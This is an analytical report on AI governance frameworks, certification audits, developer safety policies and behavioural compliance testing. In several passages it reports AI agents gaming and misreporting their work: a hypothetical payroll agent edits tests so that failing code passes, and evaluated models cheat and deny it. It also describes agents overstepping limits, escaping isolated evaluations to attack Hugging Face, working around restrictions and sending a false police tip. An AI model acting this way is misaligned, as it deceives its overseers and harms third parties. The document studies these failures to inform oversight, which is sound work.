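The best evidence is in the event log, which shows that the agent failed the tests, edited a test file, then ran the tests again and passed. Anyone who read those lines in order would be suspicious. But the auditor checks only that the company keeps logs for the agent, that they cover the whole period and that someone reviews them. The dashboard makes matters worse, because it shows that the share of changes that pass their tests has risen since the agent arrived.

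So the company could pass its audit without anyone having lied to the auditor. The deception would probably be discovered only after people had been underpaid, when an employee of some customer complained about missing overtime. The standard works well from that point, because the company has to find the cause, check for similar problems and correct them. A thorough search would turn up the other 59 changes.

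Older security controls could have caught it sooner. Security teams commonly use software that watches important files for changes, and the company could have used it on the tests. If the agent had made 1,000 legitimate changes to tests that year as well as the 60 bad ones, the software would have raised 1,060 alerts, and a reviewer would have had to read about 18 for each bad change found, which is tedious but feasible. Separation of duties, the rule that nobody approves their own work, would also have helped if the company had applied it to agents and their tests. The company had used these controls against intruders and careless staff, but hadn't thought of the agent as a reason to protect the tests.

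### What governance documents cover

A payroll company that consults government documents for a list of AI risks will find far more about security than about deception. Researchers at MIT and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have mapped which risks such documents address, using an archive of AI laws, standards and similar texts. For the pilot, described in CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, they compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, then chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify more than 950 documents.

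The most detailed results are in Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*. They took the 684 American federal documents whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. For each of 24 risks, the model had recorded whether a document left it out, mentioned it briefly or described measures against it in detail. These are the results for the risks that matter most here:

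| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents that treat it in detail |
|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses of AI systems, and attacks on them | 332 (49%) | 73 |
| Loss of privacy | 184 (27%) | 48 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 (18%) | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 (16%) | 48 |
| False or misleading information | 91 (13%) | 25 |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human wishes | 38 (6%) | 10 |
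| Risks from several AI systems interacting | 9 (1%) | 1 |

Almost nine times as many documents mention security as mention AI that pursues its own goals, the category whose definition comes closest to deliberate deception by a model. But of the documents that mention AI pursuing its own goals, 26% cover it in detail, slightly more than the 22% for security. The figure for dangerous capabilities is 33%. The neglect therefore comes mostly from documents that never mention the subject.

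The figure of 38 probably understates how many documents have something relevant to deception, because deception also appears in the definition of dangerous capabilities, and a coding agent's false report might count as misleading information. The weapons figure is also uncertain, because an appendix swaps the definitions of the weapons and fraud categories. By heading, 112 documents mention weapons and cyberattacks, but by definition the number would be 160.

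The classifier also introduces error. The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that it tends to count documents as covering a risk when they only use the language of governance. In the pilot, "governance failure" was one of the most covered risks, but a note in the Initiative's *AI Governance Map* later withdrew that conclusion because the model had not interpreted the category accurately enough. Such errors are unlikely to produce a ninefold difference between security and misaligned goals, but they make small differences unreliable.

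More importantly, these are government documents, many of them bills that never became law, and not the frameworks that companies get certified against. The archive also leaves out general laws that apply to AI without mentioning it. Hung and colleagues suggest that risks with an established regulatory category, such as security and privacy, get more attention because a template for them already exists. This fits the idea that people extend what they know, though the study didn't test why people wrote the documents as they did.

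*Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, a smaller study posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, also covers company policies. It scores 21 governance instruments on 29 risks, from 0 if the instrument doesn't address the risk to 3 if it has both provisions and enforcement. The average was 0.64. Companies' own policies had the strongest coverage of risks from the most capable models, but they also have the least outside enforcement. The scores are one person's judgment, and averaging over 29 risks penalizes any instrument written for a narrow purpose, such as a law on deepfakes, which should score 0 on most of the list.

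### A simulated test of the NIST framework

Covering a risk in a document is easier than acting on it. Simons and Broniatowski (2026), in *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, tried to find out where the NIST framework stops helping. They had a language model, GPT-5.5, play a lender's top executive, line executive, middle manager and AI system owner. Each received the framework and a problem to solve.

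The problems concerned either a conventional model that scores loan risk or a language-model assistant that helps staff decide on loans. The three problems were a poorly justified refusal, an apparent disparity affecting a protected group, and staff who had come to rely on the system too much. Every combination had five answers, for a total of 120. A language model then scored each answer on whether it improved the organization's ability to govern the system and whether it plausibly reduced a risk.

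All 120 answers showed a full understanding of the role and turned the framework into suitable activities. Only 57 produced what Simons and Broniatowski call governance value, meaning the activity helped someone see a problem, make a decision or correct something. Only 22 plausibly reduced risk.

| | Conventional model | Language-model assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 60 | 60 |
| Produced governance value | 27 | 30 |
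| Plausibly reduced risk | 17 | 5 |

The assistant was harder to govern because the risk lay partly in how staff used it. Someone can change the threshold on a loan-scoring model, but no single setting controls how an assistant may influence which facts an employee notices and how they justify a decision. None of the 20 answers about overreliance on the assistant plausibly reduced risk, though most identified the right system to govern.

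Authority also mattered. All 30 answers from the top executive produced governance value, compared with 3 of 30 from the system's owner. The owner could see the problem but couldn't order anyone to stop using the system. At the payroll company, the engineer who notices altered tests may be in the same position.

The study is useful for generating hypotheses but is weak evidence about real companies, because no lender took part and a model both wrote and scored the answers. Every answer came from someone who had the framework, so the study can't show how much the framework helped or hurt. The scoring rules allowed risk reduction only for answers that already had governance value, which explains why no answer had risk reduction alone. None of the problems involved deception by the AI system. The low figure for the assistant suggests that deception would be even harder to govern, since staff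 who rely on an assistant's account of its own work may not know there is a problem.

### Can a company add deception itself?

The list of controls in Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 isn't meant to be complete, which is a good defense against the complaint that the standard doesn't mention deception. After the risk assessment, a company has to determine all the controls it needs, including any missing from Annex A, and it may design them itself or take them from elsewhere. The payroll company could have written "agent gives a false account of its work" in its risk assessment and added a control that reruns the original tests.

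A standard that named every risk would also go out of date quickly. The drafters finished this one in 2023, before coding agents were common, and an open clause lets a company add a new risk without waiting for a committee. The rest of the standard then applies, so the company must check that its treatment of the risk works, and an auditor can raise a nonconformity if it hasn't checked. An auditor might even object if the company leaves out an obvious risk, because the standard requires an assessment process that can produce valid results.

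Controls for this purpose exist. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) reviews 13 documents that propose measures against AI risks. One of them pairs the control "implement AI alignment validation system" with the risk of AI pursuing its own goals. A company could adopt that wording immediately, but it would still have to work out how to validate alignment, which is the difficult part.

There is little evidence that companies use the open clause in this way. The AI Standards Hub reports that early adopters of ISO/IEC 42001 want to treat AI risks like any other risk but find them hard to identify, because the systems change quickly and how they work is often unclear. A company in that position is likely to fall back on the risks it already knows. KPMG added AIUC-1's tests to its ISO certificate, which shows that a certified company can go beyond Annex A, but it did so by adopting another framework.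 SaferAI found that even AI developers, who have more reason than most companies to think about deception, have very weak published protections against loss of control.

The direct evidence would be in the Statements of Applicability, which must reflect all the risks a company has identified and the controls it chose. A researcher could collect a hundred from companies that use agents and count how many mention false reports by an agent. If most did, the complaint about the standard would be much weaker. But companies have an incentive to leave this risk out, because listing it commits them to a control that may be expensive and may fail an audit.

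### The 2026 incidents

Two incidents at leading developers in 2026 involved AI agents that did things nobody had asked them to do. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unapproved message board. About 700 joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

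Anthropic's report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, followed on 9 October and disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by American government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal. In one case, which Fortune reported, a Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police treated the tip as spam but called the two months it took to detect and report it "unacceptable."

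Anthropic had announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025 and also held an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate and a SOC 2 report. OpenAI had a SOC 2 report covering the business versions of ChatGPT and its API, through which other companies' software uses its models. The July attack began in an internal evaluation, which a report on products sold to customers needn't cover. Anthropic's management-system certificate could cover internal work, as Auditdata's does, but only if that work is within its scope. The incidents therefore don't show that an auditor missed something, but they do show that a customer can't rely on a developer's certificate for assurance about everything the developer does with its models.

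On one reading, the agents' own behavior caused the attack. No outsider had stolen a password or taken control of them. They had the necessary skills because the evaluation was meant to measure such skills, and they used them on a target outside it. A risk assessment organized around intruders would have looked for danger in the wrong place. American federal documents offered little help with risks from several AI systems interacting, which only 9 of the 684 documents in Hung and colleagues' study mention.

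The other reading is that ordinary isolation failed. The agents should not have been able to communicate with one another or reach Hugging Face, and network controls exist to prevent this. If the isolation had held, Hugging Face would have been unaffected, whatever the agents' motives. The delay in Philadelphia was likewise partly a failure of detection, and prompt review of ordinary logs might have shortened it. Anthropic also responded with a familiar control. It suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which it could do without first understanding why Claude had worked around the restrictions.

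Both readings are partly right, because the agents' behavior explains why there was an attack and the failed isolation explains why it reached anyone. But the agents' behavior also affects how strong the isolation has to be. If each of 1,200 agents has an independent 0.5% chance of finding a way out, the probability that at least one succeeds is about 99.8%, and an agent that succeeds can tell the others. A barrier that is adequate for one program may therefore be inadequate against a large group of skilled agents looking for gaps. An auditor who confirms that the barrier exists, and even that it passed a test last spring, learns little about whether it will hold.

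The case for inherited controls is therefore strongest inside a developer's own laboratory, where the developer can cut agents off from the outside world. Customers mostly can't do that, because they buy agents to send email, edit code and use websites. They can restrict which sites and files an agent uses, but within those limits they depend on how it behaves. The Philadelphia site accepted tips from the public, so sending a false one didn't require breaking in.

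## Do frameworks grow stricter or weaker after adoption?

A framework that doesn't mention deception when a company adopts it may cover deception two years later, because companies revise their frameworks and critics press them to do better. A revision can also remove the hardest promises. Haack and Schoeneborn argued that a company may come to follow a policy it adopted for show, and they had earlier studied a group of banks that seemed to be doing so.

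### Banks bound by their own promises

In the early 2000s environmental groups campaigned against four banks, ABN AMRO, Barclays, Citigroup and WestLB, over loans for projects such as logging and palm-oil plantations. The four banks and six others responded in June 2003 with the Equator Principles, ten rules for assessing the social and environmental risks of a large project before financing it. Joining was easy, and one campaigner said a press release was enough. By May 2012 the principles had 77 adopters, and they had covered about 80% of the money lent in international project finance since 2006.

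Haack, Schoeneborn and Wickert (2012), in *Talking the Talk, Moral Entrapment, Creeping Commitment?*, studied how people talked about the principles. They interviewed 42 bankers, campaigners and others, and coded more than 750 public documents from 2003 to 2010. At first the banks mostly described the principles as a success that more and more banks were joining. Campaigners replied that banks signed because it cost them nothing and then avoided the rules, for example by relabeling a project loan as general corporate finance. From about 2007 the banks talked more about training, internal procedures and public reporting, and made promises based on their critics' complaints.

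Haack and colleagues call the first step moral entrapment. A bank that has publicly endorsed a principle can't easily say that the principle doesn't matter, so when critics point to a gap, the bank promises to close it. Creeping commitment may follow. The bank has to put someone in charge of the principles, and that person may want them to work and may side with the campaigners against colleagues. Several bankers whose employers had not signed said they feared the principles "may get out of control," which suggests they expected signing to have consequences.

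The study builds on the idea of aspirational talk, in which a company describes better practices than it has. Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen developed the idea in *CSR as Aspirational Talk* (2013), arguing that such talk can stimulate improvement, so critics shouldn't treat every gap between words and conduct as hypocrisy.

The evidence from the banks is about talk, and Haack and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that any bank changed its conduct. They also acknowledge that they can't tell whether criticism caused the change in talk. The share of press articles with a positive or neutral view of the principles rose from 35% in 2004 to 69% in 2010, but the banks could have either improved or learned to sound like their critics. One campaigner said that banks usually adopted a demand after some years, in a "very much watered down" form. Comparing the projects that banks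 refused or altered before and after joining would provide much better evidence.

Haack and colleagues suggest that easy entry helped, because strict rules might have limited the principles to a few banks. The chemical industry's Responsible Care program shows the risk of relying on this. Its members also made public promises, but King and Lenox found that they cleaned up no faster than other companies.

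### Deliberate and accidental gaps

Companies under the same pressure can respond differently. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, studied 17 multinationals through 359 interviews with people inside and outside them. Where managers knew much more than outsiders about what the company did, they deliberately chose how far to carry out a policy, depending on how they saw their interests. Crilly and colleagues call this "faking it". They use "muddling through" for companies where outsiders wanted incompatible things. There, the gap between policy and practice emerged from many local decisions without anyone choosing it, and depended on how far managers agreed about what the outside world expected.

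AI developers face both conditions: they know things their customers don't, and they receive conflicting demands. A developer can know how often its coding agent gives false reports while its customers don't, which makes it possible to fake compliance. Customers may also tell the developer that its model refuses too much, while biosecurity researchers say the model refuses too little and a government tells the developer to hurry. Disclosure would help with the first problem but do little for the second, because managers first have to decide whose demand takes priority.

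The people inside AI companies who might turn promises into practice have less power than the Equator story implies. For *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 people in the United States who worked, or had recently worked, on AI ethics at technology companies. The interviewees often managed to make procedures such as pre-release reviews or standard documentation routine. They had more trouble changing the products, because product teams had authority over those decisions. They did best when they could present a change as preparation for regulation or an improvement in product quality.

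This leaves what Ahlawat and colleagues call a minimum viable ethics, which covers little beyond compliance and quality. A coding agent's false reports fit that scope well, since customers will complain about them. But a paying customer who gets help with a pathogen has no complaint, so staff trying to prevent it would have to rely on the argument from regulation. The study is small and relies on employees' accounts of their own work, but it shows that creeping commitment can stall when a company hires the right person and builds the procedure without giving either any power over a release.

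### How companies' own structures become the legal standard

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, described a process in which a legal standard changes to fit what the organizations it regulates already do. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned American employers from discriminating but left unclear what they had to do to comply. Personnel managers and lawyers filled the gap with written policies, equal-opportunity offices and complaint procedures. These spread until any responsible employer was expected to have them. Judges then began to treat having them as evidence that an employer did not discriminate, often without asking whether they worked.

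Edelman called this legal endogeneity, because the law's meaning comes partly from the organizations it is supposed to regulate. Edelman and colleagues examined federal court decisions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly deferred to such structures. In 1998 the Supreme Court gave employers a defense against some harassment claims that depends partly on having a reasonable complaint procedure. An employee who doesn't use the procedure, perhaps because a friend of the harasser runs it, may then lose the case.

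The same may have happened to privacy law. Ahlawat and colleagues summarize the legal scholar Ari Waldman's argument that technology companies satisfy privacy rules with extensive documents and procedures, while product teams keep privacy staff out of important decisions.

Edelman's theory and the Equator study both hold that symbolic structures have real effects, but they predict different things for AI. The Equator study suggests that companies become bound by their promises, so later versions of a developer's framework should contain firmer commitments and fewer exceptions. Edelman's theory predicts that legislators and courts will come to accept developers' own documents as compliance, whether or not those documents require much.

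### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, of September 2023, is a good test of entrapment because it contained a costly promise. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fall behind. Anthropic removed that commitment in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026.

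Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that a more powerful model was available before they ended. Governments had moved slowly. No single company could meet the security requirements at the highest levels, since a RAND report had described protection against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible."

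Anthropic's argument about competitors explains why it dropped the promise better than the impossibility of a safeguard does, because a promise to pause matters most when the safeguards aren't ready. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. An executive told TIME, as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead."

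That could be true, but it assumes that a pause by Anthropic would not lead other developers or governments to slow down, and that the world is safer with Anthropic at the front. Nobody has tested either assumption. Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it describes had not yet arisen when it changed the policy.

The change was less sudden than it looked. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund of the research organization GovAI, traces an exception for careless competitors through the earlier versions. The table lists this alongside other changes Anthropic has recorded.

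| Subject | Version 1, 2023 | Version 2, 2024 to 2025 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards aren't ready | Pause training | Don't train or deploy | Promise to delay highly capable models only if Anthropic clearly leads, or if all close competitors have strong safety measures |
| A competitor is careless | Exception only in an "extreme emergency" | Anthropic may lower its own safeguards | The strictest measures become recommendations for the whole industry |
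| Testing and reporting | Full tests every three months | Full tests every six months | A public report on overall risk every three to six months |
| Outside review | No general duty | Outside experts give input | Outside experts review the report in some cases, or when the company's oversight trust requests it |

The unconditional promises have weakened, while the reporting has become stronger. Smaller revisions both tightened and loosened the rules. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that the security measures had to withstand, arguing that theft by them added little to the risk. In April 2026 it gave its oversight trust the power to approve the outside reviewers. In July it stopped promising to show the complete risk report to all staff with regular clearance and instead promised to show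 it to at least 200 employees.

Public expectations didn't prevent the reversal. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled more than a dozen conversations in which Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, reported that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. Under the theory of moral entrapment, such criticism should have pushed the company to honor its promise, but Anthropic rewrote the promise and put up with the criticism.

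Cost probably explains the difference from the banks. Suppose, with invented figures, that stronger filters cost a developer $50 million, a long pause costs $5 billion, and publicly withdrawing a promise costs $500 million in lost trust. The developer will keep its promise about filters and withdraw its promise to pause. Anthropic did build the filters, and it says the policy led it to do so. The Equator banks also lost little business by following their principles, because most of their large competitors had signed them too.

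Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to see it more favorably. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they point out that the old policy gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. They prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise that the company won't keep. They still worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the additional reports. They also note that Anthropic still sets its own goals and mostly judges its own progress.

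There is some evidence that the non-binding goals matter. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met one of them in October 2026, almost three months early. The goal was to build an internal method for getting past its biological and chemical weapons filters that did at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounty, which pays people for finding such weaknesses. But this was only one goal, and Anthropic had chosen it and been moderately confident of reaching it.

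Version 3.4 was still current when Anthropic updated its list of versions on 2 December 2026. By then the company had delayed a model, though no promise clearly required it to. TechCrunch, quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026), reported that Anthropic had postponed pre-training, the first main stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, described a delay in release, so it is unclear exactly what was delayed. Either way, Anthropic acted more cautiously than version 3.4 required, but outsiders have no commitment to point to if it acts less cautiously next time.

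Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since asked for legal limits that would also bind competitors. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects a full stop as infeasible and undesirable but proposes laws to slow development, with compulsory risk assessments, audits and limits on how fast AI may improve itself. The essay partly answers Williams and Freund, who complained in March that a company which blames a collective problem should push harder for regulation.

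### What OpenAI's framework permits and what OpenAI does

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gave the company a lot of discretion from the start. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) classified each provision of the April 2025 second version by whether it demands, requests, encourages or merely allows an action.

An analysis of OpenAI's framework found that it contains requests but no requirements. It calls for systematic tests of biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities, but gives no such priority to 21 of the 24 risk categories in MIT's catalog of AI risks. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends safeguards, but the chief executive appoints its members and can reject its advice or decide without it. The chief executive may also approve more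 dangerous models, especially if other developers have released similar ones. Both Anthropic and OpenAI had therefore written exceptions that apply when competitors are careless.

Some of this analysis is too harsh. Coggins and colleagues argue that the framework demands nothing partly because it is only a PDF file, but by that test no company policy could demand anything. They also say that the chief executive helps lead the board committee that oversees these decisions, although OpenAI had announced in September 2024 that Sam Altman was leaving the committee. Their point about authority still holds, because a rule restrains a chief executive only if someone else can enforce it, and the framework gives the safety group no veto.

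OpenAI tightened its practice after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that by August the company was rewriting its framework and had added monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20%. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposed that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier training run before continuing it. The proposal did not itself replace the April 2025 framework, because OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify it.

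OpenAI published the stricter rules on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It now trains its most capable models without live internet access, and a central system can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. It also monitors every internal use in which a model has tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October.

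Neither theory predicts this sequence well. OpenAI promised little in its framework, so those commitments could hardly have entrapped it, yet it became stricter after its agents attacked someone. Anthropic promised a lot, then weakened its framework where its commitments might have been most burdensome. SaferAI had also found that some developers' commitments weakened between versions. A visible failure seems to have changed OpenAI's behavior more than its published policy did, and harms that nobody notices wouldn't produce the same reaction. However, two companies are too few to establish a pattern.

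### Laws that enforce a company's own rules

Edelman's theory fits the legislation better. Anthropic has said it hoped policies like its own would inform AI laws, and it counts the laws of California, New York and the European Union as a success. California's law, SB 53, requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, and the state's attorney general enforces it.

The developer writes most of the standard that the state enforces. Suppose one company promises to test its models every month but misses one month in a year, while another promises to test "as appropriate" and does so twice a year. The first has broken its framework and the second probably hasn't, although the first tests more than five times as often. The law therefore encourages companies to keep their promises but also to make them vague. A company may also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new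 version and its justification within 30 days of a material change.

In *The Conscience Fallacy*, Singhal (2026) objects that such laws entrench limits set by developers and let developers decide which risks society should tolerate. The objection is strong but leaves out some of what the legislature decided itself. SB 53 itself defines catastrophic risk and requires developers to report critical safety incidents. As Singhal notes, these include a model using deception against its developer's controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke deception. A developer can't avoid that duty by leaving deception out of its framework. But the definition is narrow and would almost certainly exclude a payroll agent that lies about its tests.

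It is also unclear which document binds Anthropic. The company meets its legal duties through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. If Anthropic broke a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy, California might not be able to punish it for violating the compliance framework, though the state also prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

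The EU's code of practice gives developers less choice. A company that signs its safety chapter must have a framework, decide in advance how much risk it will accept, and assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025, but a developer that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act. The Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, that is up to $600 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation.

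Edelman's theory was about judges, so the closest test for AI will come when a court or the Commission decides whether a framework is good enough. If officials check only that the document has the required headings, symbolic compliance will be enough to satisfy the law. The laws will have made the frameworks stricter than the developers did if officials ask for test results and reject weak ones.

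### Why an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't show compliance with the EU AI Act

If a company sells AI for a use the EU AI Act classes as high-risk, such as hiring or medical triage, and follows a harmonized standard, authorities presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers. A standard has this effect only if the European standards bodies wrote or adopted it at the European Commission's request and the Commission has published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't meet these conditions, so companies that follow it don't get the presumption.

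The standard also lets a company decide how much risk is acceptable, whereas the Act applies to each high-risk system and aims to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights. If a company's triage software misses one heart attack in twenty, the company could record that rate, accept it and keep its certificate. Under the Act, an authority can still find the software too inaccurate to sell, however well the company documented its decision.

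The European standards bodies missed the Commission's April 2025 deadline for the standards. Their draft on quality management, prEN 18286, went out for public comment in October 2025, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* still described the set as drafts in 2026. Until the Commission publishes the references to the standards, a company has to show compliance directly against the text of the Act. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can help, since many of the same records are useful, but it carries no presumption of conformity. Developers of general-purpose models can rely on the code of practice until a harmonized standard exists, though the code doesn't give them that presumption either.

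### Could more regulation leave companies with less control?

*The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* claims that laws might even make AI harder to control if they multiply the documents and committees that companies need. It distinguishes governance formalization (the visible committees, policies and audits) from governance control (the actual ability to change or stop an AI system), and proposes four ways in which the first can grow while the second shrinks. Authority can be scattered among departments. Companies can create bodies without power, such as an ethics committee that can only advise. They can depend on outside vendors whose models they can't inspect. And decisions can stall because nobody has clear authority to make them.

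The paper argues for the hypothesis by combining earlier theories and studies, but it runs no tests of its own. It describes its propositions as exploratory and doesn't claim that inversion happens in every organization.

The argument also has gaps. Two of its propositions could be true even if the hypothesis is false. One is that symbolic structures grow without a proportionate increase in control, but control could still rise a little. The other is that regulation makes decision-making authority less concentrated, but that doesn't necessarily reduce control, since two people who can each shut down an agent may stop it sooner than one. Dependence on vendors mostly comes from buying AI instead of building it, and a hospital that rents a model would depend on its vendor even without regulation.

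The argument is partly supported by Ahlawat and colleagues' interviews with ethics staff, who had procedures but little authority. However, the study doesn't show that their companies had more control before the procedures existed. OpenAI's central halt system is evidence against the argument, because the company introduced a new power to stop the models along with a new rule. But OpenAI was responding to an incident, so this example provides little evidence about the effects of regulation.

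The EU AI Act may eventually allow a better test than comparing shutdown times at different companies, because the same company will often run both systems that the Act classes as high-risk and systems that it doesn't. Researchers could time shutdown drills for both kinds before and after the high-risk rules apply. If shutdowns became slower for the high-risk systems but not for the others, that would be the first real support for the hypothesis.

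## Can compliance be judged by how an AI system behaves?

Laws like California's require a developer to follow its own documents. A government, or the owner of a standard, could instead set requirements for what the AI system does. Food and pollution regulators faced a similar choice long before AI, and *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) explains when each kind of rule is likely to succeed.

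### Rules on technology, performance and management

A technology rule specifies what equipment a company must use or what steps it must follow. It might require a chicken plant to use a certain type of chiller. A performance rule sets the result, such as a limit on Salmonella in the meat, and leaves the method to the company. A management rule requires the company to work out what could go wrong and plan how to prevent it. The chicken plant would identify the points where contamination could happen and set its own limits for each.

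Coglianese and Lazer think the best choice depends mainly on how similar the companies are and how easily the regulator can measure the harm. If companies work in similar ways and their methods seldom change, the regulator can find a good method once and require it everywhere. If the harm is easy to measure, a performance rule lets each company find the cheapest way to reduce it. The case for management rules is strongest when companies differ and the harm is hard to measure, because companies then know much more about their own risks than the regulator does.

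Security frameworks consist mostly of management rules, which leave the choice of controls largely to the company, though some individual controls, such as encrypting card numbers, are technology rules. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, also classify NIST's AI framework and much of the EU AI Act as management rules. They approve of this approach because a uniform performance test is a poor fit for a general-purpose model that people use for everything from coding to research. They make an exception for narrow products such as a car's AI braking system, which can take the same test as any other braking system.

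Laws that require companies to plan how they will manage a risk can work. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, compared about 31,000 American factories, some of them in the 14 states that had required companies to plan how to control toxic chemicals, and found that the rules had a measurable positive effect on environmental performance. This was despite Massachusetts not requiring companies to follow their plans. A factory that looks for ways to use less solvent may find one that saves money, and will then adopt it without being forced. But an AI developer that discovers its model could help a stranger with a pathogen would have to pay for an expensive filter and would save nothing by adding it.

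American meat plants have to satisfy both kinds of rule. They write their own safety plans, and the Department of Agriculture also sets limits on E. coli and Salmonella. Coglianese and Lazer explain that the limits aren't enough by themselves because inspectors can test only a few samples, and the meat sometimes has to leave the plant before the laboratory results arrive. AI testers likewise try only a tiny share of what users will ask, so behavioral tests would have to supplement a company's own search for risks.

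### Four ways to tie compliance to behavior

| Proposal | Who checks what | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Required test with a pass mark | A testing body runs the system on set tasks | A score worse than the limit |
| Independent evaluator with internal access | Outside researchers examine logs, training records and unreleased models | Dangerous behavior that the developer missed or left out, or a refusal to give access |
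| Safety case | The developer argues from evidence that the system is safe enough, and a reviewer looks for weaknesses | A step in the argument that the evidence doesn't support |
| Insurance priced on test results | The insurer tests the system before setting a premium | A higher premium or a refusal to insure |

A pass mark is the simplest standard to enforce, but the score depends heavily on how testers run the test. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) describes an experiment in which the security company Dreadnode gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions. Under the ordinary instructions, 37.1% of the passes involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution. Explicit prohibitions and a warning that cheating meant failure cut the models' tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%, though four models cheated more. A standard therefore has to specify the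 instructions as well as the pass mark, and the instructions should resemble what customers write.

Evaluators with internal access can find things a score leaves out. In *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, Constantin (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most wouldn't admit it when asked. An evaluator who relied on the models' own answers instead of the logs would have missed this. Evaluators also need expertise. Coglianese and Lazer cite a government audit that found meat inspectors, though present in every plant, often lacked the technical knowledge to judge the plants' safety plans.

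Safety cases are common in dangerous industries. Britain required them for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988, and OpenAI adopted them in its rules of November 2026. The payroll company whose coding agent altered tests in 60 of its 5,000 changes a year could write a simple one. If rerunning the original tests catches 98% of such changes, about one a year will get through, and the company could argue that this is acceptable. A reviewer would ask how the company got the 98% figure. When Dreadnode's researchers told models not to cheat, the remaining cheating shifted from web searches toward probing the test's infrastructure. If the payroll agent also found a new way to cheat, the old catch rate might no longer apply.

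An insurer would use the test result to set a price. Suppose a company gives an agent 10,000 tasks a year, one cheat in 1,000 leads to a claim, and the average claim is $50,000. The insurer can expect to pay $5,000 a year if the agent cheats on 1% of tasks and $50,000 if it cheats on 10%. With a hundred clients at each rate, it would expect about 10 claims a year from the first group and 100 from the second. If the two groups cost the same, the insurer would have a financial reason to replace the test. The US Environmental Protection Agency has tried using insurers' engineers to check chemical plants' accident plans.

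### What a 5% pass mark would guarantee

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, includes a test that could serve as a performance rule. Gray Swan puts agents in 25 scenarios and averages the share of runs in which they cheat. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. One agent that had to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was using and didn't report it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of the 20 models, at 0.8%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8%, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

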